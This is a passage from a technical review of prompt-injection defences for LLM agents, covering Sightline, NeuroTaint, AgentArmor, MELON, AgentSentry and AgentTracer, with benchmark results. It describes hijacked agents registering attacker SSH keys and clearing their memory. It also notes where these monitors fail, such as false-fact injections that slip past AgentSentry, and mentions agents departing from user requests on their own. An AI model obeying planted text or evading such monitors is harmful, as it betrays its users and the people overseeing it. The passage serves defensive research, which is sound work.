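High attention to an input doesn't prove that the model used it. An attention head may give an input most of its weight and then discard the information from it, or a second head may cancel the first head's effect. In one of the team's examples, the model attends to both a query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of the prompt), but only the query affects the answer.

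Low attention to an input doesn't prove that the input had no effect on the output. The team constructed a head that gives an input only about two parts in a billion of its attention, yet changing the input reverses the output because the change attracts attention. They found nothing this extreme in their data. For each of the 11,746 true flows they examined in Qwen3-8B, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave the input a weight of 1 per cent or more.

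Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use:

1. It runs an open model once over the recorded prompt and output.
2. For each input and each head, it records the average reading mass, the highest reading mass, and the input's share of the attention that the head gives to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this makes 3,456 numbers per input.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these numbers into one score. The team fitted it to calls for which they already knew which inputs reached the output.
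4. Sightline keeps the input's label if the score is above a threshold and removes it otherwise.

In the example with the delimiter, the query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7. Averaging the heads in each layer, instead of keeping them separate, made Sightline clearly less accurate on every model.

One pass takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, far less than per-call labelling. If the agent's own model is open, Sightline can record the attention while the model writes, which adds about 2 per cent to the running time. If it is closed, a different open model can read the recorded text instead. This worked about as well in tests, but the tests used open models in place of closed ones, with at most about 8 billion parameters and written reasoning turned off. The result may not hold for a large commercial model whose reasoning the provider partly hides.

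Sightline's training examples came from a process much like PRISM's, with three large models voting on each input, so its accuracy mostly measures agreement with those models. In a separate test that didn't depend on their votes, the team planted unique names and numbers in prompts. Sightline reported the flow in all 476 cases where the output repeated one word for word.

### Setting the miss rate

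The threshold determines how many true flows Sightline misses. The user chooses a maximum miss rate α, such as 1 per cent, and sets the threshold with labelled calls from n groups of related programs. Sightline picks one true flow at random from each group, ranks the n flows by score, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

With 1,000 groups and α at 1 per cent, k is 10. A true flow from a new program is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001. Sightline takes only one flow from each group because when it misses one flow from a program, it tends to miss others from that program too.

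This procedure, called conformal calibration, works with any score, but a poor score leads to a threshold that removes very few labels. GIF gives many confident true flows a score near zero, so the threshold must be even lower to avoid missing them. At a 1 per cent miss rate, GIF eliminated at most 12 per cent of spurious flows, which are inputs flagged by conservative merge that did not influence the output. Removing inputs one at a time eliminated 13 to 19 per cent, and RTBAS's attention screener eliminated 15 to 29 per cent. Sightline eliminated 43.9 to 65.6 per cent, depending on the model.

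The guarantee holds on average, and some flows are much more likely to be missed than others. In one test with an overall miss rate of 5 per cent, Sightline missed 10 per cent of the true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. A user can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence, but doing so keeps slightly more spurious labels.

### An example with 1,000 inputs

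Suppose an agent's calls have 1,000 inputs in total and 13 per cent of them, or 130, don't affect the output. The other 870 are true flows.

| Method | Spurious flows reported | True flows missed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative merge | 130 | 0 |
| Opaque call | 0 | 870 |
| Sightline at a 1% miss rate | 45 to 73 | about 9 |

Sightline removes 57 to 85 of the 130 spurious flows. It also removes about 9 labels that it should have kept, so between one in seven and one in ten of its removals is a mistake. (The 9 is approximate, because the guarantee applies to calls rather than to individual inputs.)

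The user loses nothing from this trade if the 9 inputs are harmless paragraphs from a manual. But if one is a planted instruction, the agent could send an email that conservative merge would have blocked.

### Sightline in an agent

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, across 120 tool-calling steps. They set the maximum miss rate at 5 per cent. Sightline removed 50.0 per cent of the label creep (labels that conservative merge had added from inputs with no effect). Its miss rate over whole episodes (runs of the agent on one task) was 3.9 per cent. The next-best method, AttnTrace, removed 38.3 per cent of the label creep, and the others removed at most 15.7 per cent.

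The team then applied a rule that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label. None of the 34 attack calls got through, but with so small a sample, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Conservative merge would also have blocked all 34, so any advantage of Sightline would have to come from blocking fewer harmless calls. The team counted labels rather than finished tasks, so it is unclear how much more useful the agent became.

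### Calls unlike the calibration data

The promised miss rate holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Ordinary differences between programs don't seem to matter much, since Sightline still missed about 1 per cent of true flows when the team calibrated it on one collection of programs and tested it on another. The agent test used calibration data from other episodes of the same benchmark, so the new calls were bound to be similar.

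An attacker has no reason to write text that resembles the calibration data. Sightline's evaluation didn't include an adaptive attack, so nobody knows how often Sightline would miss text written to get past it. RTBAS is less exposed to this problem because it hides text before the agent's model acts, whereas Sightline examines a tool call after the model has read everything.

Errors also add up over a long task, because Sightline examines one call at a time. Suppose planted text passes through ten model calls before it causes harm, and each call has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the label. The label then survives all ten calls about 90 per cent of the time. At the 5 per cent limit from the agent test, that falls to about 60 per cent.

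## Following untrusted content through an execution log

An execution log records what an agent read and did, but not which text led to which action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that tries to reconstruct those connections after a run ends. Unlike Sightline, NeuroTaint follows text across a whole run, and into later runs if the agent saved the text in memory. It uses prompts, tool calls, results, memory operations and written reasoning, and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

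### Three routes from source to sink

Cai and colleagues distinguish three routes by which text from a source can reach a sink.

In *explicit content propagation*, the untrusted text or its meaning appears in the arguments of the sink call. Suppose a museum's web page gives a Sunday closing time of 4 pm, and the agent emails the user's friend to suggest arriving well before four. The email repeats the page's information in different words.

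In *implicit control influence*, the text changes what the agent does without appearing in the call. If a forecast page predicts rain, the agent might book a restaurant table indoors instead of in the garden. The booking doesn't mention the weather, so comparing it with the forecast would not reveal the connection.

In *asynchronous provenance reuse*, the agent stores the text in memory and uses it in a later session. For instance, it might save a note about a supplier's delivery days and later use it to schedule a delivery. The later session's log does not include the original web page, so an investigator who read only that log would not find the source. This route always combines with one of the other two, because the stored text must still appear in the later call or influence it.

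NeuroTaint should report all three examples even though they are harmless, because it detects influence and leaves the user to decide whether that influence was a problem. Influence is also different from justification. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent records that a false note in memory can cause an action without providing any real support for it.

### How NeuroTaint audits a run

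The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A policy file lists the tools that count as sources and sinks. While the agent runs, NeuroTaint records each tool call in a provenance graph. The nodes of the graph are calls, and the links carry labels that show which source a piece of text came from.
2. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels with it. When a later session retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores the labels. Retrieval alone doesn't trigger a report.
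3. At each sink, NeuroTaint collects every source text whose labels lead there and compares it with the arguments of the call. It has four comparisons, starting with the cheapest and most exact, and stops when one of them finds a match.
4. If none of them does, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

The first comparison looks for an exact marker. NeuroTaint appends a random string to a source's result before the model reads it. If the same string turns up in an email, the agent almost certainly copied it from that result. This check produces almost no false alarms but detects only copying. Cai and colleagues expect the marker to survive most summaries, although a model that cuts a document short drops the end first. The marker must be in place before the run, so the check can't be applied to an old log.

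The second comparison measures overlap in wording:

overlap(a, b) = |LCS(a, b)| / min(|a|, |b|)

Here a is the source text, b is an argument of the sink call, and the vertical bars mean length. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. NeuroTaint reports a flow if the overlap is at least 0.15. If length is counted in words, a 20-word email that shares a series of five words with a 300-word page scores 5/20, or 0.25. Three shared words would reach the threshold, and a long page might contain "the", "to" and "of" in the right order by chance. Cai and colleagues chose a low threshold because sink arguments tend to be short.

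The third comparison measures similarity of meaning:

similarity(a, b) = e(a) · e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖)

A small model turns each text into an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. With only two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. NeuroTaint normally reports a flow when the similarity is at least 0.60, but requires at least 0.85 for text that came from memory or a document search.

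Similarity works poorly when a long page contains one planted sentence, because the embedding mostly reflects the rest of the page. The fourth comparison therefore splits the source into fragments of a few sentences and compares each with the sink's arguments. It reports a flow if a fragment reaches the similarity threshold and the match has at least 10 per cent coverage.

All four comparisons would probably find no match between the forecast and the restaurant booking. In that case, NeuroTaint copies the agent's context and replaces the source text in the copy with a neutral placeholder. It gives both versions to a language model, which predicts whether the agent would still make the same call with the placeholder. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

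This last step is only a model's judgement, because NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to see what it would do. The model also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, but Cai and colleagues warn that this is not a calibrated probability. An answer with a score of 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. Because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, it has the same problem with repeated information as the removal methods in the previous section.

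### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled flows from source to sink, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, text from the source should reach or influence the sink, and in the rest it shouldn't, although the run may still include both. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and counted it as flagged if NeuroTaint reported a flow in at least three runs.

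NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, of which 187 were correct and 16 were false alarms, and it missed 13 flows. This gave it a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. It found all 75 flows that the researchers had designed for the marker, overlap or fragment comparisons, 75 of the 85 that depended on similarity of meaning, and 37 of the 40 that depended on the model's judgement. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times.

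NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in TaintBench's 200 harmless scenarios. Fourteen of them came from scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it. TaintBench has 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got every one wrong. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been like this, precision would have been about 65 per cent. This is a concern for an agent that spends all day researching one subject, since much of what it writes will resemble pages it didn't use.

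The paper also lists a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what it calls "safe-control policies". If this means harmless scenarios had their own threshold, the test understates false alarms, because an investigator with a real log doesn't know in advance which runs are harmless.

The researchers also wrote the 400 scenarios themselves. They adapted a common set of templates to each framework, so the scenarios are not independent tests. Two of the researchers reviewed the labels before anyone computed the scores, which guards against changing the labels to suit the results but not against designing scenarios around the flows that NeuroTaint can detect.

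Auditing takes little time and compute, adding an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and using about 457 tokens for each question to the judging model.

Cai and colleagues also had a second model review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide which were unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 true flows. But it was instructed to treat any test marker that reached a sink as unsafe, and a reviewer of real logs would have no such hint.

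### Why FIDES scored so low

In the researchers' comparison on TaintBench, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 true flows and 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios, so it did about as well as chance at telling them apart.

FIDES is designed to block actions based on the labels of the data behind them, so a path from an untrusted source to a sink can be reason enough to block an action, even if no text travelled along it. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm, so much of FIDES's low score reflects a difference in purpose.

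Some of it may also reflect how the researchers adapted FIDES to the benchmark. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a set-up problem than a failure to recognise particular flows. Its recall was 67.5 per cent in the other 16, compared with 54 per cent across all 20.

NeuroTaint had almost no advantage over FIDES on two benchmarks that other researchers made. Its F1 score on the basic version of InjecAgent was 0.994, compared with 0.993 for FIDES, and both scored 0.760 on a selection of cases from ToolEmu. These benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so the scores aren't evidence for or against the TaintBench result.

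### Why recall fell with a stronger agent

When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Its precision was nearly unchanged at 0.889.

One reason is that TaintBench labels each scenario by what should happen, not by what happened in a particular run. If a stronger model ignores the planted text or refuses a strange tool call, nothing reaches the sink and the log contains no flow to find, but the benchmark still counts a miss. FIDES's recall also fell, from 0.540 to 0.295, which is consistent with fewer attacks reaching a sink.

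Cai and colleagues don't separate these cases from flows that occurred but that NeuroTaint missed. A stronger model might also paraphrase more freely, making the text comparisons less reliable. To measure NeuroTaint's recall properly with such a model, a tester would have to check each run and count only those in which the text reached the sink.

### AgentArmor's typed graph

NeuroTaint reports after the agent has sent the email. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs. The system analyzes the agent's run as if it were a computer program, using two ideas from program analysis.

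AgentArmor turns the agent's run so far into a program dependency graph, which shows what each step depends on. The tool name and each argument get separate nodes because they may depend on different things. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a colleague a reminder, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's request, but the address may depend on the result of a contact search.

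AgentArmor can't read these dependencies from the log, so it uses a language model to infer which earlier prompts and results contributed to the call. It also uses a registry that describes what each tool does, including effects the log doesn't show. For example, the log might show only that the agent copied a software project, while the registry shows that this created a folder containing someone else's files.

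The second idea is a type system. In programming, types prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a name. AgentArmor's types record how confidential and how trustworthy a piece of data is, each on a scale of low, medium and high. It applies them in three steps:

1. It assigns types to the data and tools listed in the registry.
2. It works out the types of other nodes by following the graph. A node that depends on several others gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trustworthiness among them.
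3. It checks every link. Data may not flow to a place with a lower confidentiality level, and untrustworthy data may not influence something that requires trustworthy data. Individual nodes can have additional rules.

For the assistant that emails a summary of a supplier's page, a suitable policy might require a trustworthy recipient but accept an untrustworthy email body. AgentArmor would then allow the email, because the recipient came from the user. If the recipient came from the page, AgentArmor would stop the run.

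The second step resembles conservative merge, except that labels spread only along the dependencies the model has found. This should reduce label creep. However, the rules are exact but check a graph that is only the model's estimate. If the model misses a dependency, labels don't spread along it and the rules may pass a dangerous call.

In the main comparison on AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41 to 3 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72 per cent of its tasks with AgentArmor and 73 per cent without it. But AgentArmor stops the whole run when it finds a violation, so the user's task fails too. A GPT-4o agent completed only 48 per cent of its tasks across nine types of attack.

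AgentArmor did worst on simple attacks that gave the agent a direct command, catching 40 per cent of them. Most of its failures occurred when users had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. By default, AgentArmor then treats the document as trusted, including anything an attacker has added to it. A stricter setting catches more of these attacks but also blocks legitimate requests of the same kind.

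A run with AgentArmor took 20.89 seconds. Building the graph took about 70 per cent of that time, and checking the types took about one second.

### Running the step again without the user's request

NeuroTaint uses a model to predict what an agent would have done in different circumstances. While the agent is still running, a defence can instead change the circumstances and observe what the agent does. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. If the agent would make the same tool call without that request, something else is probably directing it.

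At each step, their program, also called MELON, does the following:

1. It lets the agent's model propose its next tool call as usual, but doesn't run the call yet.
2. It gives the model the same tool results without the user's request. In place of the request is a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It saves any tool calls that the model proposes in this second run.
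4. It compares the agent's real call with all the saved ones, using the same similarity formula as NeuroTaint. If the similarity is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

Suppose the user wants a calendar entry based on a web page, and the page contains a planted instruction to send an email. The second run will probably propose the email. If the agent's real call creates the calendar entry, the two calls don't match and the agent continues. MELON stops the agent only if it tries to send the email. MELON keeps the second run's saved calls for later steps because the agent may finish the calendar entry before it obeys the planted instruction.

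On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the defence reduced the average success rate of four types of attack from 16.06 to 0.24 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 69.08 to 58.78 per cent under attack and from 80.41 to 68.04 per cent without an attack. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it can happen at the same time as the first, which reduces the delay.

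MELON wrongly stopped 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are real security risks, but a user whose to-do list is legitimate would still consider the interruption a false alarm. AgentArmor has trouble with the same kind of request, because the user has given outside text the authority to direct the agent.

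The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. Of these, 48 worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it couldn't have caught them. Comparing the replies as well made the results worse, because the wording differs between the two runs even when the tool calls are the same. In one test, the attack success rate rose from 0.95 to 17.33 per cent.

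The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers a different version of it, which averages the results of n neutral requests. If harmless calls have an average similarity of μ to the calls from these runs, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where θ is the threshold. With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the limit is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018.) This would require 100 extra model calls at every step. The formula also assumes that the runs err independently, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same tool results each time.

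### Weakening or removing the untrusted text

Another approach keeps the user's request and changes the untrusted text. *AttriGuard* (2026) weakens any instructions in the tool results, replays the step, and allows a tool call only if the model still proposes a similar one. Otherwise, the agent gets an empty result with a warning and continues. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses the removal method from the previous section and intervenes only if an untrusted passage has more influence than the user's request.

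Changing the text can also affect harmless calls. If the user asks the agent to email an address on a web page, removing that address will change the call even though nobody has attacked the agent.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, try to remove only the planted instructions. Their program, also called AgentSentry, saves the agent's state after each tool result. It then tests the next action with up to four replays, none of which can affect anything outside the agent:

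| | Original tool text | Cleaned tool text |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Which call does the agent propose? | Does it still propose that call? |
| Probe | Does the text try to direct the agent, and to do what? | Does that action disappear? |

The probe is a fixed question that replaces the user's request. It asks the model to quote any passages meant to control the agent and to state the action they call for. AgentSentry deletes the quoted passages to produce the cleaned text.

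AgentSentry's main test raises an alarm if the agent's proposed call and the probe's action both disappear when the model reads the cleaned text. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the user wants to schedule lunch, and a calendar entry contains planted instructions to read and forward the user's email. The probe found the instructions immediately. But the agent's next two calls looked up a contact and created the lunch event, and AgentSentry allowed them because the agent also proposed them with the cleaned text. The agent then proposed to read the unread email. That call disappeared with the cleaned text, so AgentSentry blocked it and the agent continued from the cleaned version.

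Two more tests cover attacks that develop slowly. One checks for a shift away from the user's request over three steps. The other checks whether the agent's current call matches an action the probe found earlier.

### How the replay methods compare

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry and several other defences on 949 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo. They used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, all of which newer models have overtaken. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the three. The first two columns of figures are averages over three types of attack, and the last is the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

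| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12.0% | 53.4% | 66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 7.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| AgentArmor | 2.9% | 50.0% | 9.3% |
| MELON | 1.7% | 41.1% | 14.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

None of the 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry with any of the three models. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true success rate for attacks like these could be as high as 0.39 per cent. Across the three models, the agent completed an average of 76.1 per cent of its tasks under attack.

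Most of AgentSentry's advantage in completed tasks comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. In one part of the benchmark, the agent completed 92.3 per cent of its tasks under attack. When AgentSentry instead stopped the run at each alarm, the agent completed 55.4 per cent. No attack succeeded in either case.

The rivals' figures deserve some caution, because Zhang and colleagues ran all the tests themselves and their own program performed best. In their tests with GPT-4o, MELON intervened in 23.7 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with the 9.3 per cent Zhu and colleagues had reported. AgentArmor intervened in 11.3 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent its developers reported. Differences in model versions or set-up could explain some of these gaps.

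AgentSentry also did worse when the researchers made the attacks harder. In 96 longer workflows, the planted text had to persist through many steps, pass through memory, or combine with text from other sources. Eleven of these attacks succeeded (11.5 per cent), and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows. Half of the attacks tried to make the agent add material to an email the user had requested. Seven of these 48 succeeded, compared with 43 without the test for gradual shifts.

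The researchers then wrote 36 adaptive attacks aimed at AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry. With so few cases, the true bypass rate could be as high as about one in three.

AgentSentry roughly doubles an agent's running time and token use. Under attack, the average run took 50.1 seconds instead of 26.4 and used twice as many tokens. Even without an attack, harmless tasks took 38.0 seconds instead of 17.1 and used two and a half times as many tokens. In the same tests, runs under attack took slightly longer with AttriGuard (53.2 seconds) and AgentArmor (55.9 seconds) than with AgentSentry.

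Both adaptive attacks that got past AgentSentry planted a false fact instead of an instruction. The tool result presented the attacker's chosen recipient as ordinary data, and the agent used it to do what the user had asked. Cleaning the text didn't help because it contained no injected instruction to remove. NeuroTaint's text comparisons might trace such an address back to the page it came from, but they would trace a correct address the same way.

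## Tracing a suspicious action back to the planted text

An investigator has one advantage over the live defences in the previous section, which is knowing that a particular call was wrong. For example, a file may have disappeared, or a customer may have received an email that nobody meant to send. The investigator has to search a long execution log for the injection point, so that someone can remove the planted text, and find every other call that the text caused, because the call that raised the alarm may not be the most harmful one.

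*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a user asks to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains planted instructions. The agent still uploads the release, but along the way it also registers the attacker's SSH key (a credential for accessing repositories), reads the user's received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory.

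If the call that clears the memory triggers an alert, it may look like a minor fault, but an investigator who traces it back will discover that the attacker still has a working key. The investigator can then revoke the key and check what has happened in the repository.

The four calls are hard to connect. The calls that read the emails and clear the memory take no arguments, so a method that links calls by shared values can't connect them to the others. Linking each call to the one before it doesn't work either, because the user's own calls are mixed in with the attacker's.

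### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer, published in October 2026, starts from the log and the suspicious call:

1. It searches the log for records that match the call's operation, target and arguments. It keeps the part of the log between that call and the user request that came before it. If several records match, it tries the most recent first and stops when it has reconstructed a complete attack.
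2. It builds a graph of which result informed which decision. The nodes are the user's request and the things that tool calls fetched or created, such as web pages and files. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning and extracts what each decision relied on. AgentTracer then matches the decision to a successful call and draws a link from what informed the call to what the call produced. It ignores failed calls.
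3. It works out what the user authorised.
4. It compares each call with that authorisation in three respects: the action, its target, and any constraints on it.
5. From the suspicious call, it follows unauthorised calls backwards until it finds no earlier one. If the trail starts at outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source, and the log entry where it arrived as the injection point. Otherwise it doesn't blame an injection, since the agent may simply have misunderstood the user.

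In the software example, AgentTracer works back from the call that cleared the memory, through the other three calls, to the release page. It stops there because the user asked for the release, so fetching the page was authorised. The upload was authorised too, so AgentTracer doesn't count it as part of the attack.

The third step is difficult because users rarely mention everything a task requires. Someone who asks an agent to send a report doesn't usually add that the agent may find and open the file. AgentTracer therefore has a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. For each kind, it lists which supporting steps may come first, what the agent may do if something fails, and what to check.

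In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to send an outside auditor a summary of a payroll file, but only if the total exceeds $1 million. Opening the file is an authorised supporting step. Deleting it would be an unauthorised action, emailing the summary to someone else would be the wrong target, and sending the summary when the total was $900,000 would break a constraint.

AgentTracer also allows documents a limited role when a user tells an agent to follow one, a kind of request that caused trouble for AgentArmor and MELON. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. If the user asks the agent to follow the steps in a manual, and the manual refers to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may supply data but no further steps. These limits wouldn't expose a false payee in the bill, because the user has authorised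 the bill to supply the payee.

### Results on 600 attacks

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, kept the logs of those that succeeded, and marked the injection point and the malicious calls by hand. They randomly chose 300 logs from each benchmark and mixed them with five months of ordinary logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ordinary logs contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls, or about 3,000 for each malicious call in a typical attack.

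AgentTracer located the injection point in 565 of the 600 attacks (94.17 per cent), with rates of 93.33 per cent on AgentDyn and 95.00 per cent on InjecAgent. Its average path precision, the share of the calls it reported that belonged to the attack, was 93.56 per cent. Its path coverage, the share of the malicious calls that it found, was 90.25 per cent.

The 9,000 harmless calls probably made the test less difficult than their number suggests, because AgentTracer is given the suspicious call and its first step removes most of the others. On another 100 attacks, the researchers replaced this step and the other cuts with a language model that read the whole history. The model located 89 per cent of injection points, compared with 91 per cent for the normal version. Cutting the history mainly makes tracing more efficient, since reading all of it took 31 per cent more time and 51 per cent more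 tokens.

The authorisation step matters much more. When a language model judged each call against the user's request without the knowledge base, the share of injection points located fell from 91 to 64 per cent.

Every case in these tests was a real attack, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would blame planted text for an agent's own mistake. The researchers did check the authorisation step on 100 logs without attacks, where it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links in the graphs, or 3.5 per cent. These figures exclude another 25 flagged links in which the agent really had departed from the user's request on its own. If an agent oversteps like this after reading an innocent web page, the trail would start at outside content, and AgentTracer could report the page as an injection.

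AgentTracer also traces only backwards from the alarm. If the new SSH key had raised the alarm, the log segment would have ended before the memory was cleared, so the investigator would have had to look for the clearing separately.

### The methods in the comparison

Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer with five published methods and two general agents. The five include NeuroTaint and AgentArmor from the previous section.

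*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system designed to block attacks as they happen. AuthGraph builds two graphs. For the first, a planning model lists the expected calls and where each important argument may come from. The planning model initially sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so text planted in a tool result can't affect this plan. The second graph records what the agent did, and AuthGraph looks for differences between the two.

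Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. Booking a flight is part of the plan, but AuthGraph blocks a booking that uses this code because the code should have come from the flight search. It would miss a false code in the flight search results. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40 to 1 per cent, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79 to 76 per cent.

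*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another live defence, is designed to protect tasks in which the user leaves the details to a document, such as paying the latest electricity bill. A plan based only on the request can't contain the right amount or account. ARGUS instead divides everything the agent reads into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous, depending partly on whether earlier trusted evidence supports it. Before a call that changes something, it traces each argument to the passages behind it. If any of them is anomalous, the benign passages alone must be enough to justify the call. The call must also stay within the user's original task.

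Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks against a GPT-4o-mini agent. It reduced the attack success rate from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent. Attackers who had its full specification and adapted their attacks to it succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time. These adaptive attacks worked best in messages between agents, where the success rate rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, a record format for audits modelled on the lists of components that software companies keep. It connects a list of the agent's models, tools, skills and stored memory to a graph of its goals, reasoning and actions. An auditor finds where a risk entered, traces backwards to its cause and forwards to its effects, then checks details such as permissions. Tracing forwards would help with calls the agent made after the alarm. The developers showed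 Agent-BOM working on four staged attacks.

The general agents, Codex and OpenClaw, traced the attacks from the logs without a specialised method. Each method received the same 100 attacks, with the suspicious call identified in each.

| Method | Attacks detected | Injection points located | Malicious calls found (coverage) | Reported calls that were malicious (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
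| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88.3% | 75.4% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |

### Detecting an attack and locating its source

NeuroTaint detected 98 of the 100 attacks but located only 40 of the injection points. In at least 58 cases, an investigator would have known that an attack had occurred but not where it came from. If they removed the wrong web page, the next agent could still read the planted text.

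Detecting an attack is easier than locating the injection point because any convincing sign of an attack is enough. To locate the injection point, a method has to choose one log entry among all those the agent read, and several may have influenced the suspicious call. Detection was especially easy here because every case was an attack, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent in the first column.

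The way the researchers used NeuroTaint may also have contributed to its low score. Its most reliable check depends on random markers, which logs from other benchmarks wouldn't normally contain. It was also designed to connect a source with a sink, not to list every call in an attack. This fits its high precision and low coverage. Most of the calls it reported were malicious, but it missed about half of the attack.

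Several of the other methods were also tested on a task they weren't designed for. AuthGraph, AgentArmor and ARGUS are meant to stop a bad call before it runs, which they can do without knowing the whole history behind it. Agent-BOM normally collects its own data through a plugin, so ordinary logs may have lacked much of what it needs.

Yao and colleagues used released components for ARGUS but rebuilt some of the other methods from their published descriptions because the complete code wasn't available. The paper doesn't list which ones. A rebuilt program may work less well than the original, and the researchers had more reason to perfect their own method. AgentTracer's lead of 18 percentage points over AgentArmor in 100 cases is too large to be chance, but another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

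Surprisingly, the general agents Codex and OpenClaw found about as many injection points as ARGUS and AuthGraph, although they missed more than half of the malicious calls. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a general agent with one of the strongest current models might do better.

The best method also depends on what the investigator needs. The attacks in this comparison averaged four malicious calls. For a typical attack, AgentArmor would report nearly all four plus about three harmless calls, while AgentTracer would report three or four of the malicious calls and rarely a harmless one. An investigator who must find every key that an attacker registered might prefer to check AgentArmor's longer list.

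### What the log must contain

AgentTracer needs a log with the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record all of these, along with the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions.

Many logs don't contain enough detail to trace a suspicious action back to the planted text. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) describe an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an application that had produced a report with false information. The log showed that the false information came from the application's document collection and not from a web page. But it didn't record which function had loaded which document, and the code contained 1,518 function calls that could have let the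 false information in.

The program Origin analyses an application's source code to narrow the list of possible function calls, and it identified the right one in all eight incidents in the study. If the log includes that call's arguments, the investigator can name the file to delete. If it doesn't, the developers at least know to record them next time. Origin works only for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents that choose their own tools.

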